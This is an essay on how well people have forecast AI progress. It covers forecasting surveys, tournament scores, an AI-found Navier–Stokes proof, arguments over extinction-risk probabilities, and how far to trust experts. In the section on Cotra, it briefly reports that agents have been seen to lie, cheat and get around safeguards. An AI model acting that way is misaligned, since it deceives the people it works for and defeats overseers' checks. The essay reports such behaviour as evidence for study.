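*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examines 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. People whose dates had already passed had favoured the same interval, so a new prediction of "about twenty years" looked just like the failed ones.

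Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The cluster of predictions around twenty years is still a reason to distrust a lone pundit's date. But few of the predictors attached a probability, so nobody can tell whether they were nearly certain or making a best guess.

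Forecasts of narrower achievements were more accurate. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened about six years later and judged them "just right" overall.

### How recent forecasts fared

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He took the forecasts from a survey of researchers, some public predictions, an article of his own, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he had joined in August 2025. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

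The table gives some of the results. The first forecast comes from Murphy and colleagues and the others from Todd.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
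| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Only 23% of the experts had expected a FrontierMath score of 90% or more even by 2030.

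Todd blames his own low forecasts on two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the new pace and the old one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. At a steady pace of improvement, a score that has doubled from 2% to 4% would later double from 10% to 20%. The mistake is to expect another gain of two points, from 10% to 12%.

Even forecasters known for predicting that advanced AI will arrive early were surprised. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. The 1.7 figure is uncertain because they derived it from a METR estimate with a wide range.

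Todd's comparison has weaknesses. He chose which forecasts to include after he knew the results, and he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Most of his measures also depend on how good the leading models are. If models improve faster than people expect, test scores, task lengths and revenue will all beat the forecasts, so the five misses are closer to one mistake than to five separate ones. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

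Some forecasters also predicted AI test scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%; the actual score was 40.7%. But its forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

Company leaders' forecasts look accurate only under a lenient rule. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as false, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes that AI was writing 90% of even Anthropic's own code a month after the deadline. Todd's rule would have given Amodei until September 2026. Sceptics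 also made some correct predictions. Gary Marcus, for example, said that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks he had proposed with Miles Brundage.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's own scores

A fairer test uses questions that forecasters answered before anyone knew which ones would make them look good. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them all. On four questions about AI, participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

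| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This supports Todd's ranking of the two groups.

Across all subjects, though, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. On green technology, both overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. The median expert forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. So experts may have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, and AI did change rapidly.

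Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Both rules had an advantage, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025 the expert panel forecast the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

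On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and writing and checking a computer-verified version took another 17 hours.

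Hardly anyone expected this so soon. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. As late as June 2026, Howlett (2026) reported on results that seemed to challenge AI's promise for this sort of problem in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*.

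The panel's question may still stay open for years, because it requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that someone has found a solution. The institute will not consider a proposed solution until a suitable journal or other outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process was "deliberately unhurried". It repeated the point about the process in its December *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), while calling the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance".

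Such statements arguably already count as credible reports, but the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, read the terms more strictly in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He put the chance of a "yes" at only 2% by the end of 2027, because the two-year wait made that almost impossible, but at 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

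If his reading is right, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. Todd calls his own estimate of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off". If that was his answer to the panel's question, a "no" could still earn him a good score.

Exact wording affects other questions too. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

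### What one early result can show

Fine print matters less for the 2040 question, because fourteen years leave plenty of time for the Clay Mathematics Institute to finish. Suppose the answer is "yes". Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score for questions like this, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better:

- An expert who said 81% scores (1 − 0.81)² = 0.036.
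- An expert who said 30% scores (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49.

The optimist clearly did better on this question, having given the event a probability of 81%, 2.7 times the cautious expert's 30%. If you had trusted the two experts equally beforehand, your trust in the optimist should rise from 50% to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.30) = 73%, which still leaves a 27% chance that the cautious expert had the better view.

The early date strengthens the optimist's case. If each expert had assumed that, throughout the fifteen years, the problems had the same chance of being solved in any year they were still open, the optimist would have given a solution in the first year a probability of about 10%, and the cautious expert about 2%. Such an early solution was unlikely under both forecasts, but less so under the optimist's, so your trust in the optimist would rise to about 82%.

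One event can't add much confidence that experts are too cautious. An expert who gives each of ten events a 30% chance should expect about three to happen, so you need to see the other nine outcomes to judge whether the expert is too cautious. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds less evidence than it seems to, because it and the first event both followed from the same leap in AI's mathematical ability.

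The cautious experts were wrong about how soon AI would produce great mathematics, if their low estimates reflected doubts about AI rather than about paperwork. They may still be right about robots, jobs or the economy. A computer can check a proof, which gives AI a clear target, but most human work has no such target.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who compare AI with electricity, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of extinction risk are far less useful than forecasts like these. Narayanan co-wrote the panel's first paper, so he doesn't object to forecasting in general.

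Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that if a government restricts what people may do, it should have reasons that someone who doesn't already share its beliefs could accept. A probability can be such a reason if it comes from a sound method, and they consider three methods.

An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes among similar drivers. This requires a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. As far as anyone knows, no species has built a machine more intelligent than itself. You could compare AI with earlier technologies, none of which caused human extinction, or with the arrival of humans, which was disastrous for many other animals. The estimated risk depends largely on which comparison you use, and there is no data to settle which is right.

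Nobody has a tested theory of how an AI far more capable than people would behave. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the risk from asteroids without having seen a catastrophic impact. They know how many large asteroids there are and how they move, and they have tested the theory behind their estimates on many other objects.

Personal judgement is the remaining method. People can reasonably trust a weather forecaster's judgement because the forecaster makes a prediction every day and learns the result the next morning. Nobody can check predictions of human extinction this way, because extinction could happen only once and there would be no survivors to check them.

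Ordinary scores don't help much with smaller disasters either, because they hardly penalise forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. If one forecaster gives each disaster on a long list a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%, their Brier scores for a disaster that doesn't happen are 0.0001 and 0.000001. That gap is tiny next to the gap of 0.45 between the two experts on the Millennium Prize question, although the first forecaster's estimates are ten times higher than the second's. It would take about 300 separate cases without a disaster before the evidence favoured the lower estimate by 15 to 1.

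Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these numbers shouldn't guide policy. Their argument is convincing against using a 5% risk of extinction in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were an accident rate. But it also applies to a government that does nothing because an expert put the risk at zero. That the numbers are unreliable doesn't show that the danger is small, and governments still have to decide what to do about it.

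### Can agreement come in time?

Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but she is more sympathetic to their argument than most people who share her worries. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they would help it reach the truth. Science has similarly strict rules about evidence, so it accepts some true claims much later than an ideal reasoner would. She still wants to keep the rules because she expects that governments that felt freer to act on weak evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI laws.

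She worries that AI is moving faster than research can. In 2025, a METR trial suggested that AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. Within a year, the trial's design had stopped working. When her colleagues tried to study the tools of late 2025, some participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do their usual tasks without AI.

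Cotra thinks agreement could still come in time, though she doesn't say how likely that is. She is hopeful because there is now so much to study. People used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run unsupervised, and all of that has happened. Researchers have thousands of public examples of agents that lie, cheat or get around safeguards, so they can test some of the old arguments on real systems.

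Cotra and the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about extinction, but all three accept that today's estimates fall short of scientific standards. They also disagree about how much harm it would do to wait for better evidence. Waiting would do little harm if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will change society gradually, but if Cotra is right, the evidence may arrive too late to be of use.

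*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* offers governments a way to act without agreeing on a forecast. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, and governments could plan for the rapid arrival of AGI in the same way. They could also decide beforehand which events would make them revise their assumptions, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. This is sensible advice, but governments can't prepare for every disaster, so they still need rough probabilities to choose which ones to plan for.

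### Does building AI teach people to predict it?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree about something she can't judge for herself. He suggested that she look at five things:

- the experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other's objections
- whether other experts agree
- credentials, and what people who can assess experts think of them
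- interests and biases
- track records

Several of these tests don't show which side to trust on AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, so their credentials can't settle their dispute about the risk of extinction from AI. They won it for what they had built, which doesn't prove that they can predict what others will build. Both sides have interests that could bias them. Agreement among researchers is evidence only if they reached their views independently. If nine researchers adopt a tenth's opinion because they admire him, their support adds no evidence.

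Track records are the most promising test, because they let a layperson check an expert whose reasoning she can't follow. In Goldman's example, someone who doesn't understand an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

By this test, building AI does seem to help people predict it over short periods. Early in 2025, Demis Hassabis said Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. A rival company published a solution about twenty months later, so he was nearly right about the date. Mayland says this remark influenced his forecast more than anything else. Insiders can also know things that nobody else could. For example, OpenAI began training the model behind its proof on 28 August 2026 and had the proof on 5 September.

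Only a few people at a few companies have that advantage. Most of the researchers whose median answer was 2054 also build AI systems, and that answer was off by almost thirty years. Their work gives them no regular practice in forecasting the whole field, and nobody tells them how accurate their forecasts were.

### From test scores to extinction

The simplest estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction multiplies the chance that someone builds extremely capable AI by the chance that such AI would then kill everyone, so it depends on more than the speed of progress.

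Suppose Maria puts the first chance at 50% and the second at 2%, which makes the overall risk 1%. Her colleague, who has an excellent record of predicting AI test scores, puts the first chance at 90%. If Maria defers to him on that, her estimate of the overall risk rises to 1.8% (0.9 × 2%). But if he also puts the second chance at 50%, his own estimate is 45%. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the second chance, which predicting mathematics scores gave him no practice at estimating. It depends on what goals such an AI would have, how governments would respond and how hard it is to kill every human being.

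The same reasoning limits how much the superforecasters' mistakes matter. They underestimated AI progress, so their 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 may well be too low. In its 2026 forecasts, the panel judged a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 to be five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives 1.9%, which is still below the 3% that AI experts gave in the same tournament. This is only a rough guide, since the panel's forecasts were not about extinction.

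In the tournament, the people who did best on the short-term questions were about as worried about long-term risks as the others, and all the correlations were close to zero. The results cover only 38 questions, few of them about AI, so they can't rule out a connection. But neither the worried nor the unworried can cite them as evidence that better forecasters share their view.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how quickly their accuracy falls as questions become less ordinary.

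Forecasters could build a more relevant record by predicting harm on a smaller scale. For example, the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050. The experts saw a one-in-four chance that such a disaster, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together, these imply about a 15% chance by 2031, which is soon enough to check. If forecasters answered dozens of questions like this, about hacked power grids or weapons that pick the wrong target, their scores would show who understands how AI goes wrong and how well people contain the damage. Extinction would still be far more extreme than anything they had practised forecasting.

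The answers to the next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament are due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.
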